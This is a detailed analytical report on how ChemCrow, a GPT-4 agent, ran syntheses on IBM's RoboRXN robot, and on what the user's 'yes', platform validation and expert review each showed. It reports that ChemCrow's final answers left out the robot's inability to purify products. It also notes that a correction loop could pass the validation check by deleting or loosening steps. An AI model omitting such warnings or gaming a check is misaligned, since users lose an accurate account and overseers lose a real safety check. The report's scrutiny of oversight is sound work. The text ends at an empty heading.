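# Human confirmation and platform validation in ChemCrow's syntheses on IBM's RoboRXN robot

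## ChemCrow, RoboRXN and the records of the four syntheses

ChemCrow is a chemistry agent built on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. An agent here is a program that lets a language model call other software, feeds the results back to it and repeats this until the model gives a final answer. In 2023 ChemCrow's developers connected it to RoboRXN, an IBM Research robot for chemical synthesis that takes instructions over the internet. They reported that the combined system had made four known compounds: the insect repellent DEET and three catalysts named after the chemists Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto.

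Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) write in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the journal article on ChemCrow, that the system ran these syntheses autonomously. But between the user's typed request and the robot's first movement there were a planning service, an automatic check of the procedure, a language model that edited whatever failed the check, and a request for the user's permission. A saved log shows how these fitted together for two of the four compounds, but for the other two this has to be inferred. The system dates from 2023 and is now a historical case.

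### How the agent works

Bran and colleagues note that GPT-4 could not reliably convert systematic chemical names into structures or multiply two five-digit numbers. Exact software already exists for both, so ChemCrow uses tools for such tasks. The version in the journal article has 18 tools, including a web search, a name-to-structure converter, lookups for hazardous substances and several links to IBM's chemistry services.

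At the start of a session, the program gives GPT-4 the user's request, a list of the tools with each one's purpose and required input, and a format to follow. GPT-4 first writes a "Thought", usually a sentence on where the task stands and what should come next. It then writes "Action" with the name of a tool, and "Action Input" with the input for that tool. Text generation pauses while ordinary code runs the tool and adds the result to the text under the heading "Observation". GPT-4 continues from there with another Thought.

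In the DEET session in ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs*, the repository where the developers published their logs, the user asked for an insect repellent without naming one. GPT-4 searched the web for "common insect repellent molecule", and the Observation was the single word "DEET". GPT-4 then called the name converter.

According to Bran and colleagues, ReactionExecute, the tool that leads to the robot, requests a synthesis plan, obtains the robot's version of the procedure, and runs a second loop in which a language model deals with errors and warnings. It then prompts the user for permission, launches the synthesis and returns a success message. In the outer loop, all of this counts as one Action followed by one Observation. GPT-4 calls the tool and later receives its closing message, which need not mention any edits made along the way.

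### From a name to a list of steps

The name converter returns SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), which represents a molecule as a line of ordinary characters. Letters stand for atoms, with lower case for those in aromatic rings. Parentheses enclose a side branch, an equals sign marks a double bond, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. The notation mostly omits hydrogen. DEET is written `CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1`. From left to right, this describes a nitrogen atom carrying two ethyl groups (chains of two carbons), a carbon double-bonded to oxygen, and a six-membered aromatic ring with one more carbon attached.

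Retrosynthesis is the practice of working backwards from a compound's structure to find a way to make it. The chemist looks for a bond that a known reaction could form, cuts it on paper, and checks whether suitable starting materials for the two halves are available. If not, the chemist cuts further. In DEET, the natural place to cut is the bond between the nitrogen and the carbon that carries the oxygen, which leads back to diethylamine and 3-methylbenzoyl chloride.

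RXN for Chemistry, IBM's online prediction service, automates this search. IBM Research's account of the project, *RoboRXN*, compares the method to translation between Italian and English. A neural network converts the SMILES of the starting materials into that of the product. IBM opened the service in August 2018 and added retrosynthesis the following year, after working with chemists at the University of Pisa. According to its documentation, the service predicts reaction outcomes, retrosynthesis routes and experimental procedures, using models trained on 2.5 million reactions.

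The procedures matter most for the robot, because a route gives the ingredients but leaves out the amounts, the order of addition and the stirring time. Another IBM model, trained on written laboratory recipes, fills these in and produces an action sequence, a procedure in machine-readable steps such as Add, Stir, Concentrate and Store. IBM Research reports that its top prediction of a reaction's product is right more than 90% of the time, but this figure does not measure how often a predicted procedure works in a reactor. Bran and colleagues note that RoboRXN could not always run the predicted procedures without changes.

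### The robot

RoboRXN couples these models to commercial laboratory hardware. The equipment maker Chemspeed (2020) identified the hardware in a September 2020 notice as one of its automated synthesis workstations. In February 2022, Chemspeed's *IBM Expands AI-Driven Materials Discovery Capabilities, Signs New Industry Collaborations* (2022) still described RoboRXN as working with the firm's synthesis equipment. A message in the ChemCrow log for DEET about a step with no equivalent "Chemspeed instruction" is further evidence that RoboRXN used Chemspeed hardware.

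The supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024) gives some details of how the robot ran the four syntheses. Each took place in a 100 ml stainless-steel reactor, after three rounds of vacuum and nitrogen to remove the air. Liquids were added by volume. Ricci's catalyst needed a solid ingredient, which sat in the reactor in a glass ampule until a rise in pressure broke the glass.

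IBM had shown the system to journalists in August 2020. Chemistry World reported that the robot took less than an hour to make 3-bromobenzylamine, a candidate molecule from IBM's search for Covid-19 treatments. It used lithium aluminium hydride, a reagent so sensitive to moisture that the reaction is awkward even by hand. It then stopped the reaction with brine, filtered the mixture and analysed it by LC-MS, which separates the components of a mixture and measures the mass of their molecules. IEEE Spectrum's *Robotics, AI, and Cloud Computing Combine to Supercharge Chemical and Drug Synthesis* reported that the whole synthesis and analysis took eight steps and that the results arrived as a PDF.

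RoboRXN could already carry a reaction through from instructions to measurement three years before ChemCrow used it. But Wendy Warr, a cheminformatics consultant, told Chemistry World that she expected a lot of manual work in preparing the materials and setting up the robot. Instructions can be sent over the internet, but someone still has to fill the bottles. People presumably did this work for ChemCrow's syntheses too, though the supplement does not identify who prepared the solutions or weighed the solid into its ampule.

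### The four targets

DEET, or N,N-diethyl-m-toluamide, is a common insect repellent. The other three targets are organocatalysts, small organic molecules that speed up a reaction without a metal. All three are thioureas, in which a carbon atom is double-bonded to sulfur and single-bonded to two nitrogen atoms. The hydrogens on those nitrogens can form hydrogen bonds with a reacting molecule and hold it in position. This allows Takemoto's catalyst to favour one mirror-image form of a product over the other.

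Each target takes one reaction step. For DEET, the amine displaces the chlorine of an acid chloride, a reactive relative of a carboxylic acid. For the thioureas, an amine adds to an isothiocyanate, a group in which one carbon has double bonds to both a nitrogen and a sulfur. All three thiourea syntheses use the same isothiocyanate.

| Target | Partner of the amine | Amine | Published log of the robot run |
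|---|---|---|---|
| DEET | 3-methylbenzoyl chloride | diethylamine | yes |
| Schreiner's catalyst | 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenyl isothiocyanate | 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)aniline | no |
| Ricci's catalyst | 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenyl isothiocyanate | (1R,2S)-1-amino-2-indanol | no |
| Takemoto's catalyst | 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenyl isothiocyanate | trans-N,N-dimethylcyclohexane-1,2-diamine | yes |

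This chemistry is easy for a trained person, but GPT-4 without tools could get it wrong. Its six-step plan for synthesizing Takemoto's catalyst does not lead to the product, according to the supplement. ChemCrow used IBM's planner and proposed the single step. Because the routes were so short, most of the remaining difficulty was in adapting an ordinary procedure to a particular machine.

Part of that fitting concerns amounts. RoboRXN received most of the starting materials as stock solutions, with the reagent already dissolved at a known concentration, so the robot could dose it by volume. A 1 molar (1 M) solution contains one mole (a fixed number of molecules) of a substance per litre, so 1 ml contains 1 millimole (mmol). To supply 1.5 mmol of isothiocyanate for Ricci's catalyst, the robot needed 1.5 ml of a 1 M solution in tetrahydrofuran (THF), a common solvent.

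### Three things "approval" can mean

In the ChemCrow case, "approval" before a synthesis ran could refer to any of three acts, and one can happen without the others. The word doesn't necessarily mean that a chemist read the recipe and agreed to it.

Platform validation automatically checks whether the robot can carry out an action sequence. It returns errors and warnings, for instance that there is not enough solvent. Passing does not show that a procedure is safe or will yield the right product, since a robot can also mix incompatible liquids.

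The user confirms the launch. In both published logs, ReactionExecute prints "The reaction is ready to launch. Confirm?" and waits for a yes or no. A yes shows that a person let the synthesis start, but not how much that person had read or knew about the reaction.

In expert review, a chemist reads the procedure and judges it sound and safe. The same chemist may well type the "yes", and may have studied every line beforehand, but the log would look the same if a newcomer had typed it without reading anything. Evidence of expert review has to come from elsewhere, such as a signed form, an email or a statement in the paper.

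ChemCrow also has hazard-check tools that look up whether a substance is listed as an explosive or a controlled chemical. These tools work from the substance's identity and are separate from RoboRXN's check of the procedure.

### What the developers published

Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) first described ChemCrow in an April preprint with four authors, when the agent had 13 tools. By the October 2023 version, the agent had 18 tools, two co-authors from IBM had joined, and the paper described ReactionExecute. The journal article followed in May 2024. Its supplement gives the laboratory procedures for all four compounds, including quantities, temperatures and the mass measurements that identified the products.

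The remaining source is the repository, chemcrow-runs. Its files are notebooks, which store program code together with its output. They separate text that a person typed during the session from text that the program printed. They do not record anything that happened outside the notebook, including conversations in the laboratory and work that someone may have done directly on IBM's website.

The article and the repository's README both describe the collection as complete, but the folder for robot runs contains only two notebooks, one for DEET and one for Takemoto's catalyst. Ricci's catalyst has a notebook only among the 14 general test tasks, where the assignment was to plan a synthesis, and no file carries Schreiner's name. The article also quotes a request to find and then make a thiourea catalyst for the Diels-Alder reaction, a standard way of building six-membered rings, but neither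 robot log begins with that request. The README does not explain the gap, and nothing about the gap suggests concealment. Still, there is no public record of what the platform rejected or what a user typed for Schreiner's and Ricci's catalysts.

The two surviving logs probably come from different builds of ChemCrow. The tool that launches the robot is called "RXNExecute" in the DEET log and "Execute synthesis" in the Takemoto log. The Takemoto session also loaded 19 tools, one more than the article lists. Differences between the sessions may therefore be due to changes in the software as much as to the chemistry.

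Reading the code would settle some of these questions, but the public ChemCrow package is incomplete. According to the October preprint, it contains 12 of the original tools. ur-whitelab's *Chemcrow* (2023), the package's project page, attributes the omissions to restrictions on the use of APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another's services. An earlier release on PyPI, the standard index of Python software, also cited "dual-use concern", the worry that a tool with legitimate uses could serve harmful ones.

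None of these pages names the missing tools, but ReactionExecute is very probably among them. The project page mentions IBM's service only for planning routes and predicting products, and according to the preprint's acknowledgements, the RXN for Chemistry team gave the authors limited access to the platform solely to run the reported syntheses. If ReactionExecute is missing, the package lacks the code that corrected the procedures and prompted the user to confirm the launch, and the best evidence of how that code behaved is the paper's short description and the two logs.

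## How the paper's versions describe human involvement

The public ChemCrow package probably lacks ReactionExecute, so the developers' paper is one of the main sources on what people did during the four syntheses. The developers revised it several times between April 2023 and May 2024. The versions differ on whether ChemCrow carried out the syntheses or only planned them, and some of the final version's statements about human involvement seem to conflict.

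### The robot leaves the preprint and returns

In the abstract of the April 2023 preprint, Bran and colleagues did not claim to have synthesized anything. They wrote that another chemistry agent of the same period focused on cloud labs, while ChemCrow focused on a large range of tasks and tools. They also warned that experiments still required thorough laboratory experience. When they repeated the comparison in the 2024 article, they added that their work included a connection to a robotic synthesis platform.

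The paper added the robot soon after April 2023. A preprint that predates the fourth version, from June, cites IBM's RoboRXN page as accessed on 12 May. In it, Bran and colleagues reported that ChemCrow had "planned and executed" the syntheses. Its authors included two IBM researchers, Oliver Schilter and Carlo Baldassari. The Methods described a tool for the robot, then called RXNExecute, which asked the user for permission before a launch.

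The authors removed all of this from the fourth version, where they wrote only that ChemCrow had "autonomously planned" the syntheses. They restored it in the fifth version, from October 2023, and kept it in the journal article.

| Version | Claim about the syntheses | IBM co-authors | Robot tool with request for permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint of May or June 2023 | "planned and executed" | yes | yes |
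| Fourth version, June 2023 | "autonomously planned" | no | no |
| Fifth version, October 2023 | "planned and executed" | yes | yes |
| Journal article, May 2024 | "planned and executed" | yes | yes |

The robot had made all four compounds before the authors dropped the claim, although comparing only the June and October versions could suggest that the runs took place between them. The earlier preprint has an appendix with laboratory procedures for all four compounds, including measured masses of 192.14 for DEET, 501.02 for Schreiner's catalyst, 413.14 for Takemoto's and 421.08 for Ricci's. Bran and colleagues give the same values in the 2024 supplement. The published DEET log also uses the name RXNExecute, which fits a run from that spring.

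The authors do not seem to have explained the removal, so the possible reasons given here are guesses. IBM may not yet have cleared the robot work for publication, or the authors may have worried about misuse. They withheld the complete code in the earlier preprint because of "current safety concerns". The two IBM researchers had probably not left the project, because Bran and colleagues listed both as authors of a 2023 Swiss conference abstract that otherwise follows the wording of the June preprints.

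The earlier preprint describes ChemCrow's work as "the first chemistry-related LLM [large language model] interaction with the physical world". The article softens this to "one of the first".

### Two ways of asking the user

In the Methods section of the peer-reviewed article, Bran and colleagues write that ReactionExecute "requests permission from the user to launch the synthesis", the same words as in the earlier preprint. It is not known whether a referee asked about this step. The files listed with the article are the supplement, a reporting summary and evaluation data. They include no referee reports, though the journal may have published some separately.

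In the Methods, Bran and colleagues also describe a tool called Human, which lets GPT-4 send the user a question and wait for the reply. GPT-4 may use it when it is stuck or unsure what to do next. They add that a user can give the agent a standing instruction to ask for permission before certain tasks, such as launching an experiment on the robot.

The two mechanisms offer different protection. According to the Methods, the request in ReactionExecute is part of the tool's own sequence, so it should appear without GPT-4 having to initiate it. The Human tool is a safeguard only if the user gives the instruction and GPT-4 follows it. Neither of the two synthesis requests quoted in the article contains such an instruction. In both published robot logs, the launch question came from ReactionExecute.

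### What "autonomously" can cover

In the article's Results section, under "Autonomous chemical synthesis", Bran and colleagues write that ChemCrow "autonomously ran the syntheses" of the four compounds. They say that a person typically has to fix the invalid steps when the robot cannot run a predicted procedure as it stands. ChemCrow instead retrieves the platform's validation messages and edits the procedure until it passes, "thereby removing the need for human intervention".

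According to the Methods, a user has to answer yes or no before the robot starts, and so can stop the synthesis. This contradicts "autonomously" if that word means that nobody did anything between the typed request and the robot's first movement.

The contradiction disappears if the word covers planning and correction but not the launch. The text supports this reading, because the remark about human intervention ends a sentence about people repairing invalid steps and so most naturally refers to those repairs. ChemCrow would then choose the molecule, find the route and correct the procedure, while the user could still refuse to launch the synthesis.

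The description of another experiment in the same article supports the same conclusion. In this experiment, ChemCrow helped to find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of particular wavelengths. Bran and colleagues put this under "Human–AI collaboration", and in the abstract they write that ChemCrow "guided" the discovery. They report that the synthesis used round-bottom flasks and column chromatography, a purification method that chemists often carry out by hand, so people probably did the bench work. Bran and colleagues seem to have used "autonomous" for syntheses that the robot carried out, whether or not someone typed a confirmation, and "collaboration" for one that needed a chemist at the bench.

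Researchers in the field also use "autonomous" loosely. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) defines an autonomous agent system as a model that continuously receives observations from its environment and acts to complete a given task. White also co-wrote the ChemCrow paper. A program that pauses for a "yes" can meet this definition, since the user's reply is another observation. The review also notes that there is no agreed terminology for agents. It cites a scale for biological research that runs from level 0, where the agent is only a tool, to level 3, where it can form hypotheses and design experiments independently. Such a scale rates autonomy by how much of the intellectual work the agent does, so a human veto at launch has little effect on the rating.

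Still, the narrower reading has two weaknesses. First, Bran and colleagues write in the abstract that the agent "autonomously planned and executed" the syntheses, so "autonomously" covers the execution too. Second, although the word could mean that the robot worked through its steps unaided once it had started, RoboRXN could already do that in 2020, without ChemCrow. ChemCrow's additions to the execution were correcting the procedure and giving the launch command, which needed the user's permission.

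The other weakness is that the correction was not always automatic. The narrower reading fits the DEET session, but in the Takemoto session a person supplied a rule that the correction loop lacked. Bran and colleagues write that ChemCrow "is able to" adapt a procedure until it is valid, and the DEET log supports that claim of ability. But as a description of all four runs, "removing the need for human intervention" is wrong for Takemoto's catalyst and can't be checked for Schreiner's and Ricci's, because no logs of those runs have been published.

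### Review by operators and chemists

But Bran and colleagues also write in the article that operators and expert chemists exercise "a heavy level of review and control" on any automated chemical platform. If so, the four syntheses had much closer supervision than a yes-or-no question would provide.

The sentence is a generalization, however. It appears near the start of the article's discussion of risks, not in its account of the syntheses, and cites no source. It does not appear in the preprint of May or June 2023. RoboRXN is an automated chemical platform, so the statement should apply to it, but the article does not specify who reviewed these four procedures, at what point, or by what standard. "Review and control" could equally mean that a chemist read every action sequence before launch or that a technician checked the reagent bottles and watched for leaks.

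The sentence is vague enough to be consistent with the claim about human intervention. Chemists may have reviewed the procedures and found nothing to change, or the operators may have only run the equipment. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that experts reviewed the procedures in these runs.

In the supplement, Bran and colleagues describe the procedures in the passive voice usual in laboratory reports (solutions "were added", the mixture "was stirred") and name no operator or reviewer. In their appendix on limitations, they discuss false statements by the model and the difficulty of evaluating and reproducing its answers, but not who should approve a launch.

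Elsewhere in the article, Bran and colleagues suggest that developers could guard against faulty reasoning by the model by adding "a built-in validation or peer-review system". This implies that ChemCrow did not have a system of the kind they meant. Chemists could still have reviewed the procedures outside the program, depending on how the laboratory worked.

The paper describes a different role for expert chemists in detail. Four of them evaluated the answers that ChemCrow and GPT-4 without tools gave to 14 test tasks. They judged the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully each answer completed the task. Bran and colleagues gave the chemists an evaluation sheet with drawings of the molecules, put the two answers in random order, and had a language model rewrite ChemCrow's answers so that their style would not reveal their source.

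The chemists in this evaluation graded written answers to tasks that included syntheses of the insect repellent DEET, Ricci's catalyst and Takemoto's catalyst. They rated ChemCrow's one-step route to Takemoto's catalyst highly. For DEET, according to Bran and colleagues, GPT-4 without tools did better because it could give a fuller answer from memory. The procedure in an answer was not necessarily the one that the robot ran. ChemCrow's plan for Takemoto's catalyst called for 0.2 ml of THF, while in the robot run the amine solution alone was diluted with 14.7 ml. The high rating is good evidence that the route was sound, but it does not show that a chemist approved the robot's procedure before launch.

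### Access to the robot

Bran and colleagues concede that someone could use the same tools one by one, "provided they had access, with likely the same result". A chemist could look up the structure, request a route from RXN for Chemistry, repair the procedure and send it to the robot. ChemCrow's contribution was to run the tools in the right order and pass results between them. The claim of autonomy therefore concerns work that a person would have done at a computer. Bran and colleagues do not claim that the agent found chemistry that the tools would otherwise have missed.

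Access matters because RoboRXN is proprietary. The October 2023 preprint, unlike the one from May or June, acknowledges limited access to the robot. This reflects a human decision made before any of the launch confirmations, when someone at IBM agreed to let the project use the robot for the reported syntheses.

That decision limited who could use ChemCrow to start a synthesis, and for what. A member of the public could not have started the robot by typing the same request. But permission to use the platform for a set of syntheses does not imply approval of each procedure, and the acknowledgement does not indicate that IBM's team read the action sequences. Schilter and Baldassari, authors who worked at IBM Research, were well placed to read them, but neither the Methods nor the supplement describes what the two did during the runs.

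### Later accounts of the runs

*An AI leap into chemical synthesis*, an undated news item from EPFL, the Swiss university where Bran and Schwaller worked, repeats the claim of autonomy but omits the launch confirmation described in the Methods. It reports that the researchers enabled ChemCrow "to autonomously plan and execute chemical syntheses", and gives the insect repellent and the catalysts as examples. It also describes how the program takes a prompt, selects tools and refines its strategy after each step.

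The news item does not mention IBM or RoboRXN either, so a reader would not learn that another company owned the robot and controlled access to it. EPFL introduces Schilter as one of its own PhD students and lists only the University of Rochester and the research organisation FutureHouse as other contributors. The item also omits that the program asked before it started a synthesis. It suggests that ChemCrow can make research safer and lower the barrier for non-experts. The confirmation matters a good deal for non-experts, since they would be asked to approve the launch.

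The 2024 review by Ramos and colleagues is more technical, but it also leaves out ChemCrow's request for permission. In their introduction, they cite ChemCrow as an example of an agent that can interpret data or experiment with robotic systems, and their account of it mentions robotic tools and safety checks. In a general passage on how agents plan, they note that human feedback is particularly interesting in fields where safety is a main concern, but they do not connect this with the yes-or-no question in ChemCrow.

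## How RoboRXN checks a procedure and sends it back

RoboRXN needs platform validation because IBM trained its procedure-writing models on accounts of work that people had mostly done by hand, with whatever equipment they had.

### From patent text to a list of actions

Chemists usually publish a synthesis as a paragraph of prose, which a robot cannot follow. In *Automated extraction of chemical synthesis actions from experimental procedures*, Vaucher, Zipoli and colleagues (2020) presented a model that translates such paragraphs into sequences of actions. The team, from IBM Research Europe, defined 28 types of action. Most correspond to a laboratory operation, such as Add, Stir, Filter or Concentrate, and each type allows only certain details. For example, Stir can have only a duration, a temperature and an atmosphere.

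A short sentence can contain several actions. If a patent describes heating aluminium chloride in dichloroethane to 50 °C, the model has to produce three: make the solution, add it to the reactor and set the temperature. The researchers first trained the model on rough examples generated by hand-written rules, then refined it on sentences annotated by people. It got every action and detail right for 60.8% of the test sentences, which were harder than average because the researchers had chosen ones that the rules handled poorly.

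Vaucher and colleagues deliberately ignored glassware and apparatus, reasoning that these depend mostly on what a laboratory has available and should not affect whether a reaction succeeds. This makes sense for describing chemistry, but an action sequence can then include steps that a particular robot has no equipment for.

### Predicting the steps of a new reaction

For ChemCrow's syntheses, the platform had to predict the steps from the starting materials and the product, because it had no written procedure to translate. Vaucher, Schwaller and colleagues introduced a model for this, Smiles2Actions, in *Inferring experimental procedures from text-based representations of chemical reactions* (2021). They used the earlier model to extract actions from a database of about 8.4 million patent reaction records. After removing duplicates and unusable records, they had 693,517 reactions, each with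 its action sequence. Smiles2Actions learned from these to translate a reaction into a sequence of actions.

In the blog post *Predicting experimental steps for arbitrary chemical equations*, a member of the IBM team described Smiles2Actions as "in essence the brain of IBM RoboRXN". According to the post, the platform converts the predicted actions into instructions and sends them to the robot.

The researchers simplified the training data in ways that matter for a robot. They removed all quantities, because the patents did not cover different production scales well enough. They also left out whether substances were solid or liquid and the concentrations of solutions. They replaced exact temperatures and times with broad ranges, each with a standard value used in the finished procedure. For example, any temperature between 10 and 40 °C becomes 25 °C, and one of the time ranges becomes a day.

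In ur-whitelab's logs, the plans for DEET, Ricci's catalyst and Takemoto's catalyst all call for 24 hours of stirring at 25 °C. These are probably standard values rather than conditions a model predicted for each compound. Smiles2Actions does not predict amounts, so the amounts in the plans must have come from another part of the platform.

### How a chemist rated the predictions

The model reproduced the patent's steps exactly for only 3.6% of the 69,352 test reactions. This figure understates the model's quality, because chemists can often run a reaction in several ways and some of the extracted patent sequences contained mistakes. Vaucher and colleagues therefore asked a trained organic chemist to assess 500 reactions. For each, the chemist saw a diagram of the reaction and two action sequences, one predicted and one from the patent, in random order and without labels. The chemist could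 accept both, either or neither.

| | Patent sequence adequate | Patent sequence inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted sequence adequate | 191 | 122 |
| Predicted sequence inadequate | 108 | 79 |

The chemist accepted 313 of the 500 predicted sequences (63%) and 299 of the patent sequences (60%). The predictions seem to have been about as good as the data behind them, though the difference is too small to show that they were better. The chemist rejected the other 187 predictions, often because of a single wrong action.

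The test relied on one chemist, who judged the sequences on paper and without quantities, and the researchers caution that it cannot measure quality across different areas of chemistry. ChemCrow's four targets needed little more than mixing and stirring, so the error rate may have been lower for reactions like these.

The researchers expected that AI would soon predict procedures good enough to run without human intervention, but wrote that, for now, the predicted sequences "should always be verified for safety prior to the actual synthesis". They did not specify who should verify them or how.

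### The programming interface

ChemCrow reached these models through IBM's API. The documentation of IBM's *rxn4chemistry package*, which lets Python programs use the API, lists the commands. Once a program has a retrosynthesis route, it can run a synthesis with five of them, in this order:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `create_synthesis_from_sequence` | Turns the chosen route into a synthesis and returns an identifier for it |
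| `get_node_actions` | Returns the actions for one node of the route |
| `update_node_actions` | Replaces all the actions of that node with a new list |
| `start_synthesis` | Starts the synthesis |
| `get_synthesis_status` | Returns the state of the run, for repeated checking |

The platform stores a route as a tree, in which each node holds the actions for one reaction step. ChemCrow's targets each took a single reaction, so each route had only one action list. Each action is a record with named fields. For Add, these include the substance, its quantity and unit, the temperature, and whether to add it dropwise. To change 10 ml of ethanol to 15 ml, a program fetches the list, changes one number and sends the whole list back.

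Because the new list completely replaces the old one, a language model that repairs one step could accidentally change or drop another. The two robot logs contain a one-line description of each correction but not the full list that ChemCrow submitted, so they are not enough to rule this out.

The documentation does not explain how the platform returns errors and warnings. It gives the return value of `update_node_actions` as a "dictionary containing the .pdf report", which looks like a copying mistake from another command. According to IBM, `get_node_actions` returns only the fields a user can edit and filters out those the platform generates automatically. The validation messages may be among the filtered fields, in which case ChemCrow must have read the platform's fuller reply.

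None of the five commands includes a confirmation step. `start_synthesis` needs only the synthesis identifier, and IBM's code example creates a synthesis, prints its actions and starts it straight away. ChemCrow's developers therefore very probably added the yes-or-no question that appears in the ChemCrow logs. A program that called the API directly could have started the robot without human confirmation, if its account had access.

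### Robot or simulator

The same command, `start_synthesis`, can start either the physical robot or a simulator, and IBM explains that the user's account must have an active key for one or the other. A status of "completed" therefore does not by itself prove that the robot made a compound.

The log of the DEET session ends with such a status. An earlier line, "Initializing synthesis in RoboRXN", doesn't settle the matter either, because ChemCrow's own tool printed it and may well have done so whichever key was active. The progress reports have no clock times, so they don't show whether the 24-hour stirring step really took 24 hours.

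The laboratory report is better evidence, because Bran and colleagues give a measured mass for the product, which a simulator could not have supplied. There is no particular reason to doubt that the robot made the compounds.

The rxn4chemistry package also contains code for retrieving a spectrometer report as a PDF. A report showing the synthesis identifier could have linked a ChemCrow session directly to a physical sample, but neither robot log includes one.

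### The correction loop

The reconstruction below marks which parts of the correction loop come from the paper, which appear in a log and which are inferred.

```
plan = create a synthesis for the target    # paper, logs

repeat:
    fetch the actions and messages          # paper, logs
    if there are no messages left:          # paper
        leave the loop
    ask the language model for a fix        # paper, logs
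    if it needs outside help:               # inferred
        ask the user for an instruction     # Takemoto log
        use the instruction in later fixes  # inferred
    otherwise:
        submit the new action list          # logs

ask the user to confirm the launch          # paper, logs
if the answer is yes:                       # inferred
    start the synthesis                     # paper, logs
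    check the status until it is done       # DEET log
```

The tool can prompt the user at two points. Inside the loop, it prompts for help with a problem that the language model has not solved. After the loop, it prompts for permission to start the synthesis. The paper describes the prompt for permission, but the prompt for help appears only in the log for Takemoto's catalyst.

In both sessions, the tool prints "Submitting new actions" once more after the last correction without describing another change, so it may send the list a final time even when there is nothing left to fix. It is unclear whether the tool limits the number of attempts. Both users answered yes, so neither log includes what happens after a no, although the tool presumably stops.

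Neither the paper nor the logs include a step in which the language model judges whether the edited procedure is still good chemistry.

### What the messages are about

The logs contain at least three kinds of message about what the robot can do, and the aspirin log may contain a fourth. Each can be traced to something IBM's researchers left out when they designed the action format or prepared the training data. These links, shown in the last column, are inferences.

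| Problem | Where it appears | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not recognise a substance | Takemoto run | The predicting model does not know what the robot has in stock, or in what form |
| There is too little solvent | Takemoto run | The training data had no quantities |
| Purify has no robot instruction | DEET run and several planning logs | The action format ignores equipment |
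| Dropwise addition causes an error | Aspirin plan | The training data did not distinguish solids from liquids |

Only one message is clearly the platform's own report of a problem with the robot's stock. It names an ingredient that the robot does not recognise. For the solvent, the log contains only the language model's correction, which raised the volume of THF to at least 15 ml. The platform's message must have concerned the volume, but its wording is unknown. The minimum is probably related to the 100 ml reactor, which may not be able to stir a very small amount of liquid.

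The Purify message is the same in every log where it appears: the action "cannot currently be converted to a Chemspeed instruction". This wording suggests that the platform does at least part of the check when it translates actions into commands for the robot. In the action format, Purify means chromatography, which separates a product from impurities. Chemists often finish a synthesis with this step, so the model learned to predict it even though the robot could not perform it.

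Users of the platform had to make similar repairs themselves. In the RXN for Chemistry tutorial *Tools available via Python API Wrapper*, the user deletes Purify from a predicted procedure because common robotic hardware does not support it. The user also switches off dropwise addition for acetyl chloride, on the grounds that the robot adds solids in "pins". Acetyl chloride is a liquid at room temperature, so either the tutorial or the platform's information about the substance seems to be wrong. Such an error in the platform's records could make a sound step fail the check or let an unsuitable step pass.

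### What passing the check establishes

A pass means the robot can carry out the steps. This matters because a robot that stopped halfway could waste materials or leave a reactive mixture standing. IBM's public documentation does not describe any check that the chemistry will work or that the mixture is safe, though IBM may have had such checks without documenting them.

The simplest way for a language model to clear an error about an impossible step is to delete the step. If it deletes a Purify step, the procedure becomes valid, but the product may be less pure. Many of the faults that led the chemist to reject 187 predicted sequences could also have passed this kind of check.

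The platform applies a chemical test earlier, while it searches for a route. A second model predicts the product of each proposed reaction, and by default the search keeps the reaction only if that model's confidence is above 0.6. This test can remove implausible reactions, but it runs before there is a procedure, so it can't detect a dangerous order of addition or a wrong quantity. It also compares one model's prediction with another's, and both models may make the same mistake.

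### The aspirin plan

In one of ur-whitelab's planning logs, a serious question about a procedure goes unmentioned while a smaller one gets a warning. The user asked how to make aspirin and what hazards the ingredients posed. Chemists normally make aspirin from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, but the plan ChemCrow obtained through RXN for Chemistry started from 2-acetoxybenzaldehyde and oxidised it with Jones reagent, a solution of chromium trioxide in sulfuric acid.

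The third of the plan's 12 steps was to add the Jones reagent dropwise at 0 °C. This step had a note that the original instructions about dropwise addition contained an error and that the user should "consult a chemist for the correct procedure". The choice of starting material had no note.

Jones reagent can turn an aldehyde into a carboxylic acid, which is the change needed here, so a model that predicts reaction products might well accept the route. But a chemist would probably question the use of a toxic chromium compound and a less common starting material when the usual method is simple. In the same notebook, GPT-4 without tools gave the usual method. Another instance of GPT-4, acting as a grader, called ChemCrow's method incorrect and gave it 6 points, while the answer from GPT-4 without tools got 9. "Incorrect" may be too strong, but the grader did identify the unusual starting material.

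The quantities also look wrong. The plan lists 500 mg of aspirin as the product of 0.6 mmol of the aldehyde. Each molecule of the aldehyde gives at most one molecule of aspirin, which has a molecular weight of about 180, so 0.6 mmol could produce at most about 108 mg. The plan has no warning about this either. ChemCrow's planning tool may have introduced the error when it put the platform's data into plain English, probably using a language model. The advice to consult a chemist may have come from the same rewriting, since it does not sound like an automatic message from a robot.

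The dropwise error resembles the one in the tutorial, where the user switched the setting off. This may be harmless for a solid that the robot can't add in drops. For Jones reagent it could be dangerous, because the oxidation releases heat and chemists add the reagent slowly to control the temperature. A correction loop that copied the tutorial's fix could therefore produce a procedure that passed the check but was less safe than the original. This did not happen in the aspirin session, where ChemCrow planned the synthesis but did not send it to the robot.

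ChemCrow repeated the warning about Jones reagent in its final answer, so the user could act on it. It was less careful with the Purify message. The plans for Ricci's catalyst, Takemoto's catalyst and a variant of paracetamol all included a note that the robot had no instruction for the Purify step, but in its final answers ChemCrow told the user to purify the product without mentioning the problem.

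### Whether IBM staff reviewed procedures

IBM's public documentation does not mention staff reviewing a procedure before the robot runs it. The API commands include no stage where a procedure waits for approval. In its 2020 account of RoboRXN, IBM Research described the aim as designing and making molecules "with as little human intervention as possible". The blog post on Smiles2Actions likewise mentions no step between predicting the actions and converting them to robot instructions.

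The documented control that comes closest is the robot key, but it governs access to the robot, not individual procedures.

Staff may still have reviewed the ChemCrow syntheses. A company might not publish its laboratory rules in a programming manual, and Vaucher and colleagues had advised a safety check before any synthesis. Whoever loaded the ingredients must have known what was going into the robot, but may not have looked at the full action sequence.

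### The platform in 2026

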